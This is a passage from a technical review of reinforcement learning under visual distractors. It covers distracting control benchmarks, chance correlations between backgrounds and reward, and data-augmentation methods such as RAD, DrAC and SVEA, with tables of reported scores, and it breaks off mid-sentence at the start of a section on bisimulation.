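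People can also misjudge which changes will affect an agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games in ways that people adapt to easily, including changes of colour, and found large drops in agents' average scores. Those averages also include changes to the gameplay, so they don't show how much the colours contributed.

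Training an agent to ignore colour can hurt its performance on tasks where colour matters. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) studied robot-control models that learn from demonstrations and follow written instructions. One task was to pick up either a red ball or a blue one, as instructed. A model trained on ordinary images succeeded 78.8% of the time. Training with random changes of hue, which teaches a model that colour is unreliable, reduced success to at most 48.8%, about what a robot with a perfect grip would achieve by choosing a ball at random.

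## Do distracting control benchmarks make the background predict reward?

Distracting control benchmarks mostly don't make the background predict reward. Researchers have added videos, new colours and moving cameras to many control tasks, but they nearly always choose these distractors at random. A random distractor can still match reward by chance, and the likelihood of this depends on how often the software draws a new distractor and how many it can choose from. An agent that trains on one unchanging scene can't learn even a chance link between the background and reward. A few researchers wanted a strong link between appearance and the task and had to build it in.

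### Driving videos behind Atari games and robots

In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) put videos of driving cars behind 16 Atari games. Their software replaced every pure black pixel with the matching pixel of a video and played the frames in order, so the motion looked natural. The videos were picked at random from a set of 840, and they used the same set for training and testing.

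Four of the games also had a version with random noise as the background. Agents generally did best with the original black background, worse with noise and worst with video. In Amidar, PPO did nearly as well with noise as with black but far worse with video. The agents trained separately with each background, so these results measure how hard the games are to learn with a distracting background. They don't measure how well an agent would do with a video it had never seen.

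The same team also tried four simulated robots, such as a one-legged hopper, and replaced the floor with video. Scores fell only slightly. But when the researchers replaced the whole picture with noise, PPO and a similar algorithm still learned to move as well as they had with a normal view. The agents had apparently found a rhythm of movements that worked without visual input. Zhang and colleagues left the robots out of their proposed benchmark and recommended using noise to check whether agents can succeed without the image.

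### One video per episode

The best-known benchmark of this kind extends the DeepMind Control Suite. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, added three kinds of distractor to six of its tasks without touching the physics or rewards:

- Colours shift at random, by at most β in each colour channel, where β runs from 0 (no change) to 1.
- The camera swings away from its usual position by up to 90·β degrees in each of three angles, and also moves closer or further away.
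- A video from DAVIS 2017, a collection of natural clips, replaces the sky. The floor stays solid in the two tasks where the body runs or walks over it, because there it matters to the task.

In the static version, each distractor stays fixed for a whole episode. In the dynamic version, the colours drift, the camera wanders and the video plays, reversing at each end. The easy setting uses β = 0.1 and 4 videos, and the medium setting uses β = 0.2 and 8 videos. The largest pool has 60 videos.

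The software picks a random video and starting frame for each episode. Raileanu and Fergus used a similar arrangement and wrote that it creates spurious correlations between backgrounds and rewards. It can, but they didn't measure the correlations, and a rough calculation suggests they are usually weak.

Stone and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps, or about 500 episodes of 1,000 steps. The formula (K − 1)/(n − 1) gave 17% for CoinRun's 34 backgrounds and 200 levels. By the same formula, the choice of video would explain about 0.6% of the variation in return over these 500 episodes with 4 videos, about 1.4% with 8, and about 12% with 60.

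In the Distracting Control Suite, coincidences between background and reward also fade as training continues, because the next episode with the same video starts from a new position. They persist in Procgen, where each level keeps its background.

Chance correlations between video and return are much larger early in training. After 50 episodes with a pool of 60 videos, an agent would have seen about 34 of them, most only once or twice, and the video would explain about two thirds of the variation in return. Agents also improve quickly at this stage, so videos that happened to appear later would be associated with higher returns. Both algorithms in the study learn from stored past experience, so these early episodes can keep influencing the agent for some time.

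A video could also predict reward within an episode. In a running task the body needs time to get going, so reward usually rises at first and then levels off. If a video always began at its first frame and played forwards, the agent could use the current frame to tell how much time had passed, and so predict the reward. Starting each video at a random frame largely prevents this.

Later researchers have changed how the software draws backgrounds, and these details matter more than the benchmark's name. *GIRL* (2026) picks a random still from a large video collection for each episode, so almost every episode has a different background. An agent could fit the returns of its stored episodes by recognising their backgrounds, as it could with 200 CoinRun levels, but those backgrounds would rarely appear again. *TaskSense* (2026) picks a new background frame at every step. Even if there were only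 5,000 different frames, they would explain only about 1% of the variation in value over 500,000 steps.

In *VIBR*, Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2023) showed their agent the same moment with several sets of distractors at once. If every background appears with every state, no background can predict anything, even by chance.

### How agents coped with the distractors

Stone and colleagues tested SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) and QT-Opt, two algorithms that estimate the value of each action. They ran each algorithm with plain images and with two kinds of random cropping, RAD and DrQ. On the ordinary tasks, where the maximum score is about 1,000, the two versions without cropping averaged 265 and 372, while all four versions with cropping scored above 800.

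The first experiment trained agents on clean scenes and then added distractors. The agents coped best with colour changes. The top methods lost half their score only when β reached 0.6, a drastic change that leaves many objects a different colour. Camera changes halved scores at β = 0.2. The agents were most sensitive to the background, and mixing a video into the normal sky at less than 10% strength halved their scores. It made little difference whether the distractors moved or stayed still.

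In a second experiment, the agents trained with the distractors they would face in testing. This brought no clear benefit for colour, some for camera position and a large one for backgrounds. QT-Opt with RAD kept 87% of its normal score with four moving videos at full strength. The videos were no easier to ignore than before, so this is strong evidence that most of the earlier loss came from unfamiliarity.

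As the number of training videos grew, scores on those videos fell, while scores on 30 unseen videos rose and then levelled off. This is probably because agents found more scenes harder to learn from but got better at ignoring scenery. A larger pool also makes chance associations stronger, but these are a less likely cause of the fall, because they should hurt scores on unseen videos too, or at least not help.

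Moving videos also lowered performance less than still pictures did once agents had trained with them. Stone and colleagues suggest that a moving video gives the agent more variety to learn from. Still pictures may also do more harm because each one lasts for a whole episode and so is paired with a single return, which makes it easier for the agent to associate the two by mistake. The published scores fit both explanations.

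The final experiment combined all three distractors, in training as well as testing. The table gives the score of QT-Opt with RAD as a fraction of its score without distractors. The "expected" column is the product of the fractions for each distractor alone, which is what we would see if the effects were independent.

| Setting | Camera only | Colour only | Background only | Expected together | Actual together |
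|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, static | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Easy, dynamic | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Medium, static | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Medium, dynamic | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

The combination was worse than expected in every setting, and the shortfall was greatest when the distractors moved. A moving camera may make it harder to tell the body's motion from the video's, though nobody tested this explanation.

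In the medium dynamic setting, the best average was 103 points. For comparison, Stone and colleagues trained agents with the camera facing away from the task. The agents that could see the task barely beat them. We therefore can't learn much from these scores about which agent is better at ignoring scenery, since none of them seems to be getting much information from the images.

### Training on a clean scene

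*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which has no distractors in training. Agents learn five Control Suite tasks in their ordinary setting and are then tested in four kinds of altered scene. Two of these, `color_easy` and `color_hard`, randomise the colours of the background, floor and body. The other two add natural videos, which replace only the sky in `video_easy` and both the sky and the floor in `video_hard`.

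The table gives the average return of a standard baseline, SAC with random cropping, on three of the tasks.

| Task | `color_easy` | `color_hard` | `video_easy` | `video_hard` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 636 | 400 | 606 | 56 |
| Walker, standing | 807 | 644 | 745 | 231 |
| Cartpole, swinging up the pole | 763 | 590 | 373 | 110 |

The sky never changes during training, so it can't have become a cue to reward, but the agent has also had no practice at ignoring anything. Stone and colleagues point out that in the ordinary Control Suite, every change in the image reflects a change in something relevant to the task. An agent can therefore treat every changing pixel as informative throughout training, but this is no longer correct once a video plays in the background.

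Training on a clean scene can leave the agent dependent on other cues. Hansen and Wang found that their baselines tended to rely on features such as shadows, which may correlate with reward but can be missing at test time. A shadow has no effect on the physics, but it moves with the body and so indicates the body's position. This association holds across episodes, so more training on the clean scene would not weaken it.

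Shadows complicate the `video_hard` results. *StarWM* (2026) likewise reports that the easy video setting keeps the ground plane and the hard one removes it. An agent in `video_hard` faces more unfamiliar pixels and also loses a floor that may have helped it judge its position or speed. The walking score falls from 606 in the easy setting to 56 in the hard one, and we can't tell how much of the drop comes from each cause. One way to find out would be to remove the floor and shadows but leave the sky unchanged.

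The size of the drop also depends on the network. In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) trained the walker with DrQ and tested it on `color_hard`. An agent with an ordinary convolutional network scored over 500, while one with a vision transformer, which processes the image as a set of patches, scored 94. They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a cube to a mark. With the convolutional network, the arm's success rate fell from 76% in the training scene to 26% across 25 scenes with different cameras, colours, lighting and backgrounds.

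These researchers also used the Distracting Control Suite. They trained on clean scenes and added the distractors only in the test, so training couldn't create even a chance link between video and return. By contrast, *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) tests on videos held out from training. Scores on the suite are therefore hard to compare across papers unless the training conditions match.

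Researchers still commonly test new methods by training agents in clean environments. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents on six clean Control Suite tasks and tested them with seven kinds of visual change. DrQ-v2, a successor to DrQ, averaged 626 points, and the best of the nine methods averaged 778.

### Building the correlation in

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) knew of no benchmark for spurious correlations between parts of an agent's state, so they made one in *Seeing is not Believing*. It has eight tasks, four in a driving simulator and four with a robot arm. In each, two things that don't cause each other are correlated in training because a hidden third factor, a confounder, influences both. For example, human activity makes traffic heavy in the daytime, so brightness predicts heavy traffic without causing it.

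In half of the tasks, one of the two features is irrelevant to what the agent should do. The test reverses the link between the features rather than just breaking it. The scores below are relative to SAC's score in training conditions, so 1.00 means no loss.

| Task | What goes together in training | SAC after the swap | RSC-SAC after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Green cube on the left of the table, red cube on the right | 0.58 | 0.98 |
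| Brightness | Heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| CarType | Slow trucks, fast motorcycles | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Wipe | The slant of a dirty patch and the side on which a cube lies | 0.16 | 0.85 |

The other four tasks link two features that both matter, such as the height of a door handle and the distance to the door. SAC's score on these tasks fell to between 0.08 and 0.81, but some of the tests also change what the agent has to do, so a drop in those is much weaker evidence of a false cue. In one, a driver who used to speed up now slows down to block the agent's car.

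RSC-SAC is the team's own method. It takes a stored state and replaces one of its numbers, feature i, with the value from another stored state k, chosen to maximise

(difference in feature i)² / (sum of squared differences in all other features)

In Lift, this tends to find a moment when the cube was in a similar place but had a different colour, as far as the data allow. A learned model then predicts the next state and reward for the altered state, and SAC trains on a mixture of real and altered experience. A penalty discourages the model from using inputs it doesn't need. The method worked well when 20% to 70% of the data were altered. Altering 1% gave no protection, and above 80% the agent did badly even in its training conditions.

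Training with random noise, a common way to make agents more robust, did not protect against the swap. In Lift, agents trained with a little noise in their inputs scored 0.96 when the test added the same noise, compared with 0.77 for plain SAC. But after the colours swapped sides, they scored 0.31, well below SAC's 0.58, so training with noise evidently did not stop them from relying on the false cue.

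The swap comes much closer than a new video to testing for a false association, because the agent has already seen red cubes, green cubes and both sides of the table. But as with exchanged backgrounds, the combination could lower the score simply because it is new. RSC-SAC's success doesn't rule this out, because its altered data include such combinations.

Colour in Lift also predicts where the cube is, which is slightly different from predicting reward. If both sides of the table are equally easy to reach, colour won't help to estimate value, but a policy could still use it to choose which way to move. This is the reverse of the Ninja example, where the background helped to predict value but not to choose an action.

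The agents in these tasks receive lists of numbers (50 of them in Lift), not images. This makes the experiment cleaner because unfamiliar pixels can't disrupt an encoder. But the results don't show how readily an agent picks out a background in an image and uses it as a cue. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that extending their method to images would require further tools, such as generative models.

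*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) adds a different kind of cue, again using numbers instead of images. Some of its irrelevant inputs follow the curve 1 − e^(−κt), with added oscillation and noise, where t is the time since the episode began and κ sets how fast the curve rises. They resemble the reward in a typical running task, which climbs and then levels off, but the agent's actions don't affect them. These inputs deliberately indicate how much time has passed, as a background video would if it always started on the same frame instead of a random one.

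### What a drop in score can mean

A loss of 300 points has a different meaning in each of these tests, depending mainly on what the agent saw in training.

| Comparison | What a lower score is evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Atari with driving videos, against Atari with black | Clutter makes the game harder to learn | Whether the agent would cope with new videos |
| Distracting Control Suite, same videos in training and test, against no distractors | Distractors make the task harder to learn or to see | Whether the agent associates any video with reward |
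| Distracting Control Suite, new videos against training videos | Trouble with unfamiliar scenery | Whether chance associations added to it |
| DMControl Generalization Benchmark, new colours or a new sky | Trouble with an unfamiliar appearance | Which part of the altered picture did the damage |
| The same benchmark, video in place of the floor | Trouble with unfamiliar scenery, or the loss of useful cues | How much each contributed |
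| Ding and colleagues' tasks with an irrelevant feature, after the swap | Reliance on a false cue, or confusion at a new combination | Whether the same happens with images |

The number of training videos in the Distracting Control Suite roughly indicates how much chance associations between background and reward could contribute to a drop in performance on new videos. With 4 training videos, these associations are so weak by the end of training that unfamiliarity is almost certainly the main cause of a drop. With 60, they could contribute more, but agents have also had the most practice at ignoring scenery.

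## How well does altering the training images work?

Researchers can rarely choose which background goes with which level, but they can change each image before the agent learns from it, usually called data augmentation. The agent trains on cropped, recoloured or filtered copies of its observations, on the assumption that the right action stays the same. When all the training levels share one background, recolouring can double agents' scores on new backgrounds. It helps much less with new levels in standard Procgen, where cropping usually works better.

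Recolouring the training images could help with both failures that scenery causes. An agent that has seen the sky in thousands of colours should cope better with a new one, and a sky that keeps changing colour can no longer indicate an easy level. Most of the experiments measure only the first effect.

### Training on altered copies

Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, tested the simplest version, RAD, which alters the images given to an ordinary learning algorithm and changes nothing else. They compared ten alterations, including random cropping, rotation, greyscale, random colour shifts (colour jitter) and randomly coloured patches over part of the image. If the agent receives several consecutive frames at once, RAD alters them all in the same way so the motion stays visible.

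Cropping speeds up learning even when the scenery never changes. In a Control Suite task where a two-legged body learns to walk, SAC averaged 42 points after 500,000 steps without cropping and 918 with it. Cropping hides the edges of the image and shifts its contents, and the shift produced nearly all of the benefit.

In Procgen, the best alteration depended on the test. After training on 200 levels, plain PPO scored 4.3 on new BigFish levels. Cropping raised this to 6.7, while a random colour filter cut it to 1.2. In StarPilot, a space shooter, cropping raised the score from 20.3 to 24.3 and the filter cut it to 11.0. But when Laskin and colleagues tested CoinRun agents with backgrounds, grounds, characters and obstacles they had never seen, the colour-changing methods beat cropping.

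RAD has a flaw when combined with PPO, as Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out. PPO limits its updates by comparing an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one. In RAD the two probabilities can come from different images:

π_new(a | f(s)) / π_old(a | s)

where f is the alteration. Before the first update the two policies are identical, so this ratio should be 1. If an agent jumps with probability 0.8 under a blue sky and 0.2 under the recoloured one, it starts at 0.25 instead. In Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, RAD with greyscale or a random colour filter did much worse than plain PPO.

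### A colour filter that keeps changing

Lee and colleagues avoid this mismatch by showing the agent filtered images while it plays as well as while it learns. Their filter, a random convolution, replaces each of a pixel's three colour values with a weighted sum of all the colour values in the 3 by 3 block around that pixel. They draw the filter's 81 weights at random at the start of every training iteration.

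The method combines two losses:

L_policy = average of −log π(a | f(s)) · R

L_FM = average of ‖h(f(s)) − h(s)‖²

L = L_policy + β·L_FM

Here R is the return, h is the feature vector just before the policy's output, and β is 0.002. The first loss makes actions that led to high returns more likely when the agent sees the filtered image. The second, called feature matching, penalises differences between the features of the filtered and original images. About one iteration in ten uses the original images, because training on filtered images alone is harder. In testing, the agent averages its action probabilities over ten random filters.

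Suppose levels with a blue sky happen to be easy. Without a filter, blue always goes with high returns, so every update can strengthen the link between them. With a filter that changes every iteration, the same sky might be orange in one iteration and dark green in the next, and the brown sky of a hard level might also turn either colour. An agent that learned "orange means easy" in one iteration couldn't rely on it in the next. A single fixed filter wouldn't help, because orange would replace blue as the sign of an easy level.

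The filter's weights are independent and centred on zero, so a patch of uniform colour becomes a random colour. The spread of possible colours depends only on how bright the original was, so over many iterations an equally bright blue and brown produce the same range. In the single-level CoinRun experiment, 100 million training steps allowed for about 11,000 different filters.

However, the filter does not remove every cue. A black pixel is zero in all three channels, and a weighted sum of zeros is zero, so a pure black sky stays black unless the software adds a constant or recentres the values first. An agent could therefore still tell apart the black and blue openings in the Ninja example. The filter also preserves most outlines, so the agent could still recognise a desert by its cacti or judge its progress from the position of a cloud.

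### Results with unfamiliar scenery

The table compares several alterations in the CoinRun experiment with one training level and in the test with photographs of dogs and cats.

| Alteration in training | CoinRun success with new backgrounds (%) | Accuracy on dark dogs and bright cats (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 40.3 |
| Greyscale | 26.9 | 70.9 |
| Inverted colours | 37.5 | 47.1 |
| Coloured patches | 41.9 | 41.2 |
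| Colour jitter | 43.1 | 43.5 |
| Random filter | 76.7 | – |
| Random filter and feature matching | 78.1 | 84.4 |

The filter accounts for nearly all of the improvement in CoinRun. Feature matching added only 1.4 points, less than the variation between runs. Greyscale probably failed because it always changes a given colour in the same way, so it adds no variety to the training images.

The test with photographs is the better evidence about false associations. In training, all the animals with bright fur were dogs, and the test reversed this pattern. The random filter raised accuracy from below chance to 84.4%, so it must have greatly weakened the association. An earlier method reached 90.3%, but it needed brightness labels and a network already trained on other photographs.

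In the larger CoinRun test, which used 500 training levels and unfamiliar artwork of every kind, the filter raised the success rate to 58.7%, compared with 39.8% for coloured patches.

Lee and colleagues also compared the filter with domain randomisation, in which the simulator varies the colours and textures. In the 3D maze, agents trained with the filter on one combination of walls and floors scored 358 points when the walls and floors were new, compared with 218 for plain PPO agents trained on 16 combinations. In a task where a simulated robot lifts a block, agents trained with the filter scored 357 with new tables and blocks, compared with 169 for plain agents trained on 25 combinations and 59 for those trained on one.

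Sixteen or 25 combinations is not much variety, and a simulator that picked new colours for every episode might have done better. Domain randomisation can also keep important colours unchanged. Dai and colleagues randomised everything except the red ball their robot arms had to reach, whereas a filter over the whole image would have recoloured the ball too.

### Penalising different answers to the same scene

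Raileanu and colleagues' method, DrAC (Data-regularized Actor-Critic), leaves PPO's main objective alone and adds two penalties:

G_π = KL[ π(a|s) ‖ π(a|f(s)) ]

G_V = ( V(s) − V(f(s)) )²

J_DrAC = J_PPO − α_r·(G_π + G_V)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. The weight α_r is 0.1. The first penalty discourages the agent from acting differently when the image changes, and the second discourages it from predicting a different value. When the alteration changes colours, the second penalty penalises the network for using background colour to estimate value. If the network predicts 9.5 under a blue sky and 9.0 under the same sky recoloured brown, G_V is 0.25.

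The extended version, UCB-DrAC, chooses among eight alterations during training. Before each update it picks the alteration f with the highest value of

Q(f) + c·√( log t / N(f) )

where Q(f) is the average return after the last ten updates that used f, N(f) is the number of times the method has chosen f, and t counts the updates. The second term favours alterations it has rarely tried. In Ninja, UCB-DrAC settled on colour jitter after about 15 million steps. In Dodgeball it settled on cropping much sooner.

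All these returns come from the training levels, so UCB-DrAC favours alterations that help the agent learn those levels. A false cue that works in training doesn't lower the training return, so the method isn't particularly likely to choose an alteration that removes the cue.

The table gives average scores over the 16 Procgen games after training on 200 levels, with PPO at 100.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
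|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random filter and feature matching | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| RAD, best alteration for each game | 109.1 | 131.3 |
| DrAC, best alteration for each game | 119.6 | 138.1 |
| DrAC, cropping in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 |
| DrAC, alteration picked at random | 99.5 | 103.4 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |

Using cropping for every game gave most of UCB-DrAC's improvement. The scores in the two rows that use the best alteration for each game are slightly inflated, because Raileanu and colleagues chose that alteration by its test scores. Using only the policy penalty gave 126.6 on new levels and using only the value penalty gave 115.4, so both seem to help. A few games with large percentage gains raise the averages, and UCB-DrAC's median was 118.5.

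Zhang and Guo (2021), in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Policy-Aware Adversarial Data Augmentation*, change each training image in the direction that most worsens the policy's training objective, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They then train on a mixture of original and changed images. In principle, this could target a background the agent has come to depend on, because changing that background would worsen the objective most. They report better scores than PPO in four Procgen games, but they didn't test backgrounds separately from levels.

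### Teaching the agent after it has learned to play

Ko and Ok found that altering images during training can interfere with learning the game. In one method, ExDA, they therefore train an agent with plain PPO first, freeze a copy as the teacher, and train the original (the student) to match the teacher in two ways:

- When the student sees an original image, it should choose actions with the same probabilities as the teacher.
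- When the student sees an altered copy, it should still match the teacher's response to the original.

The first requirement matters because an agent could avoid DrAC's penalties by responding the same way to every image. The rewards prevent this during ordinary training, but ExDA's second stage has no rewards.

PPO training takes 20 million steps, and the student then makes 30 passes over about 500,000 stored images. Both stages together took 7 hours, compared with 18 hours on the same hardware for InDA, the other method, which alternates between PPO and matching throughout training.

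The timing of the alterations matters because agents forget what they learned from them. When Ko and Ok stopped altering images after the first 5 million steps and continued training with PPO, the agents' responses to original and altered images diverged again in Chaser. In Heist, scores on new levels stopped improving as soon as the alterations did. By contrast, image classifiers can keep the benefit of alterations used only early in training.

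ExDA also lets an agent learn a game in simple surroundings first. Heist agents that trained with one background and then used ExDA scored 8.15 with 15 backgrounds, compared with 6.53 for plain PPO agents that trained with all 15 from the start.

### New backgrounds or new levels

Ko and Ok trained agents on 200 levels with a single background, then tested them separately on new backgrounds and new levels. Scores are relative to plain PPO in the same test.

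| Alteration | Method | Training levels | New backgrounds | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random filter | ExDA | 0.98 | 2.11 | 0.87 |
| Colour jitter | ExDA | 0.98 | 1.48 | 0.88 |
| Coloured patches | ExDA | 0.94 | 1.53 | 0.93 |
| Greyscale | ExDA | 0.99 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| Cropping | InDA | 1.25 | 0.94 | 1.80 |
| Cropping | ExDA | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

Every colour alteration improved results on new backgrounds and worsened them on new levels, while cropping did the reverse. Cropping was tested on a different set of games, with only Heist and Maze in common with the random filter, so small differences between rows mean little.

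The average of 2.11 is close to the 2.33 of agents that trained on the new backgrounds from the start. Climber contributes a lot to it, with a score that rose from 1.97 to 8.11, but the average without Climber is 1.78, which is still a large improvement. Because the training levels all had the same background, the agents improved by coping better with unfamiliar scenery, not by unlearning a false association.

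Colour alterations hurt performance on new levels, possibly because an agent that can't rely on colour has to rely more on shapes and positions. In a set of only 200 levels, shapes and positions can identify a level and its memorised route. This explanation fits the results, but Ko and Ok didn't test it.

Combining alterations can avoid the trade-off. UCB-ExDA chooses among cropping, recolouring and leaving the image unaltered during training, then applies ExDA with both alterations. In Heist it scored 7.86 with new backgrounds and 5.74 in new levels, compared with PPO's 5.18 and 4.13. In Chaser it scored 3.18 and 6.43, compared with PPO's 0.87 and 4.83. During training it mostly left images unaltered in Heist and cropped them in Chaser.

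Lee and colleagues' method improved scores on new backgrounds by only 8% in these tests, far less than in their own experiment. The agents trained for 25 million steps instead of 100 million, and on 200 levels instead of one. DrAC gained 86% with the same kind of filter, so the filter can't be the problem.

The improvements were also much smaller when the training levels had varied backgrounds, as they do in standard Procgen. Averaged over Climber, Jumper and Ninja, the best method with the random filter raised scores on new backgrounds by only 8%, and the best method with colour jitter raised them by 20%. The agents had apparently already learned from the varied backgrounds much of what they would have learned from the filter.

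### How much of Procgen's gap comes from colour?

The standard Procgen test uses familiar artwork, so a colour alteration can narrow the generalization gap there only by weakening false associations or by changing how the agent learns more generally. In Raileanu and colleagues' results, cropping worked best in 9 of the 16 games and a colour alteration in only 5. If colour caused most of the gap, colour alterations should have worked best in most games.

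The five games where colour alterations came out best were Ninja, Climber, Miner, CoinRun and Jumper. This may be partly because cropping works badly there. Ko and Ok didn't use cropping in four of the five, because the view follows the character and shifting the image makes the character harder to find. All five games also use the same pool of platform-game backgrounds, which only one other game shares, so another possible explanation is that this pool creates false cues.

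Scores on the training levels are a better test. The table gives DrAC's results in these five games and in the two maze games, where cropping was best. The gap is the score on training levels minus the score on new ones.

| Game | Best alteration | PPO, training / new | PPO gap | DrAC, training / new | DrAC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninja | Colour jitter | 7.4 / 5.9 | 1.5 | 8.8 / 7.0 | 1.8 |
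| Climber | Colour jitter | 8.4 / 5.7 | 2.7 | 9.9 / 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Miner | Colour jitter | 12.2 / 8.5 | 3.7 | 12.5 / 9.8 | 2.7 |
| Jumper | Random filter | 8.3 / 5.8 | 2.5 | 9.1 / 6.6 | 2.5 |
| CoinRun | Random filter | 9.3 / 8.5 | 0.8 | 9.7 / 8.8 | 0.9 |
| Heist | Cropping | 7.1 / 2.4 | 4.7 | 6.8 / 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Maze | Cropping | 9.1 / 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.3 / 6.6 | 1.7 |

Colour alterations clearly narrowed the gap between scores on training levels and new ones only in Miner. In the other four games, they raised both scores by about the same amount, so they seem to have made the agents better players without making them rely less on features of particular levels. Cropping narrowed the gap by 40% in Heist and by half in Maze, although lower training scores account for some of that.

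False colour cues therefore probably cause only a small part of Procgen's gap. The evidence isn't conclusive, because altering the colours may do some other harm while removing a false cue. It may also leave the agent able to recognise a background by its pattern.

The random filter with feature matching shows how large the harm can be. Its score of 78.0 is low mainly because it did extremely badly in a few games. On new levels, it scored 8.8 in StarPilot, compared with PPO's 24.7, and 1.7 in BossFight, compared with 7.7. On StarPilot's training levels it scored 26.3, not far below PPO's 29.8, so difficulty learning the game can't explain most of the drop. But in CoinRun, the game Lee and colleagues designed it for, it raised the score on new levels from 8.5 to 9.3.

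Raileanu and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds in images from the training levels with backgrounds from other Procgen games. They measured how much the agents' action probabilities changed, where 0 means no change, and the average was 0.25 for PPO and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC. The share of images whose features still matched the right moment in the level was 20.5% for PPO and only 27.7% for UCB-DrAC. They conclude that their agents are less sensitive to spurious correlations, but the test mainly measures how much unfamiliar backgrounds confuse the agents. UCB-DrAC's 40% higher score probably comes more from cropping than from ignoring backgrounds.

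### When colour carries information

Altering colours can destroy information the agent needs, but some tasks depend only on whether two colours match. In Heist, a filter gives a red key and a red lock the same new colour, so the agent can still pair them. Lee and colleagues make this argument about a similar puzzle with coloured keys and doors. Other tasks depend on particular colours, as in Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka's experiment with red and blue balls. If an alteration can turn red into blue, the agent can no longer tell from the image which ball is which.

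To test their method, Lee and colleagues made a CoinRun level with gold coins to collect and silver coins to avoid. The agents learned the task and still did well with new backgrounds. But the layout never changed, and they acknowledge that an agent could use the coins' positions to tell them apart. They expect the method to fail if good and bad objects differ only in colour, though using more of the original images in training might help.

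Colour is also useful in the original CoinRun, where the colours of two small squares indicate the character's speed. The filter recolours these squares along with everything else. Agents still reached 100% on the single training level, so they either coped with less exact information about speed or worked out the speed by comparing the squares with other parts of the image.

Ko and Ok did not test random colours on games where colour has an important meaning, so their average of 2.11 covers only games where recolouring should be fairly safe.

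### SODA and SVEA in control tasks

In control tasks, researchers usually train agents on a clean scene and test them with new colours or videos. Many of these agents use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the value of the next situation:

y = r + γ·Q_target(s′, a′)

Training moves the network's Q(s, a) towards the target y. Q_target is a slowly updated copy of the network, s′ is the next observation and a′ is the action the agent would take there.

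Hansen and colleagues identify two problems with altering these images. The first is that randomly altering s′ makes the target random too. Suppose the network estimates the value of the next situation as 80 from the original image and 60 from a recoloured one. With γ at 0.99, the target then differs by about 20 points depending on the alteration, although the same thing happened in the game. The second problem is that heavily altered images can dominate training and make the value estimates worse even for the original images.

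Their method, SVEA (Stabilized Q-Value Estimation under Augmentation), always computes the target from the original s′ and trains the network to predict it from both the original and altered versions of s. The policy learns only from original images, but it shares an encoder with the value estimate, so it should still benefit from features that don't depend on colour. Hansen and colleagues report that training was much more stable and that scores in unfamiliar scenes matched or beat those of earlier methods.

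SVEA might not remove a false cue from training. If blue skies went with high returns, the target would still come from images with blue skies and could still depend on them. The network would only have to learn to make the same prediction when the sky was another colour. This problem doesn't arise if the sky never changes during training.

Hansen and Wang's earlier method, SODA (Soft Data Augmentation), does not use strongly altered images for reinforcement learning. It uses them in a separate task, where the encoder sees an altered image and learns to predict the features that a slowly updated copy of the network computes from the original. This resembles Lee and colleagues' feature matching, except that SODA's policy never has to choose actions from strongly altered images.

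Both methods remain standard comparisons. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) compares its method with them and also trains on altered images, using either a random filter or a random overlay, which blends in an unrelated picture. New methods often add to image alteration instead of replacing it. *DeGuV* (2025) notes that altered images still give the agent more situations to learn, so training needs more experience.

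### Recent results with robots

Some of the largest recent improvements are in robots that learn from demonstrations. These robots have no reward signal, so their results are about unfamiliar scenes and habits copied from the demonstrations, not backgrounds that predict reward.

*Augmentron* (2026) replaced half of a set of real robot recordings with altered ones, keeping the total amount of data the same. In 150 attempts across three tasks, success with distracting objects in view rose from 18.0% to 45.3%, though the objects still caused many failures. The improvement was 36 percentage points for handling a cup and saucer, 26 for folding a towel and 20 for inserting something into a vase. Success in the ordinary setting also rose, from 66.7% to 76.7%, so the altered recordings didn't involve the trade-off that Ko and Ok found.

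*RoboAug* (2026) tested a single task against 170 unseen backgrounds. Its method succeeded 54.0% of the time, compared with 36.8% for GenAug, an earlier method of generating altered training images. In a separate test with ten distracting objects, it succeeded 90% of the time, while GenAug's success rate fell from 80% to 55%. For this method, at least, unfamiliar backgrounds were harder to handle than distracting objects.

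## Does keeping only what predicts reward remove the background?

Keeping only what predicts reward removes backgrounds unrelated to reward, but it can keep one that happened to predict reward in the training levels. Anyone who alters training images has to decide beforehand which changes shouldn't matter. The encoders in this section instead learn this from the rewards, or from the actions that earn them. Nearly all tests of these methods use backgrounds unrelated to the task, which is the easy case for this approach.

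### A distance built from rewards

Two situations are bisimilar if any sequence of actions would earn the same rewards in both. For example, a simulated walker in front of a motorway is bisimilar to the same walker in the same pose in front of a forest. The bisimulation metric turns this idea into a distance between situations s₁ and s₂:

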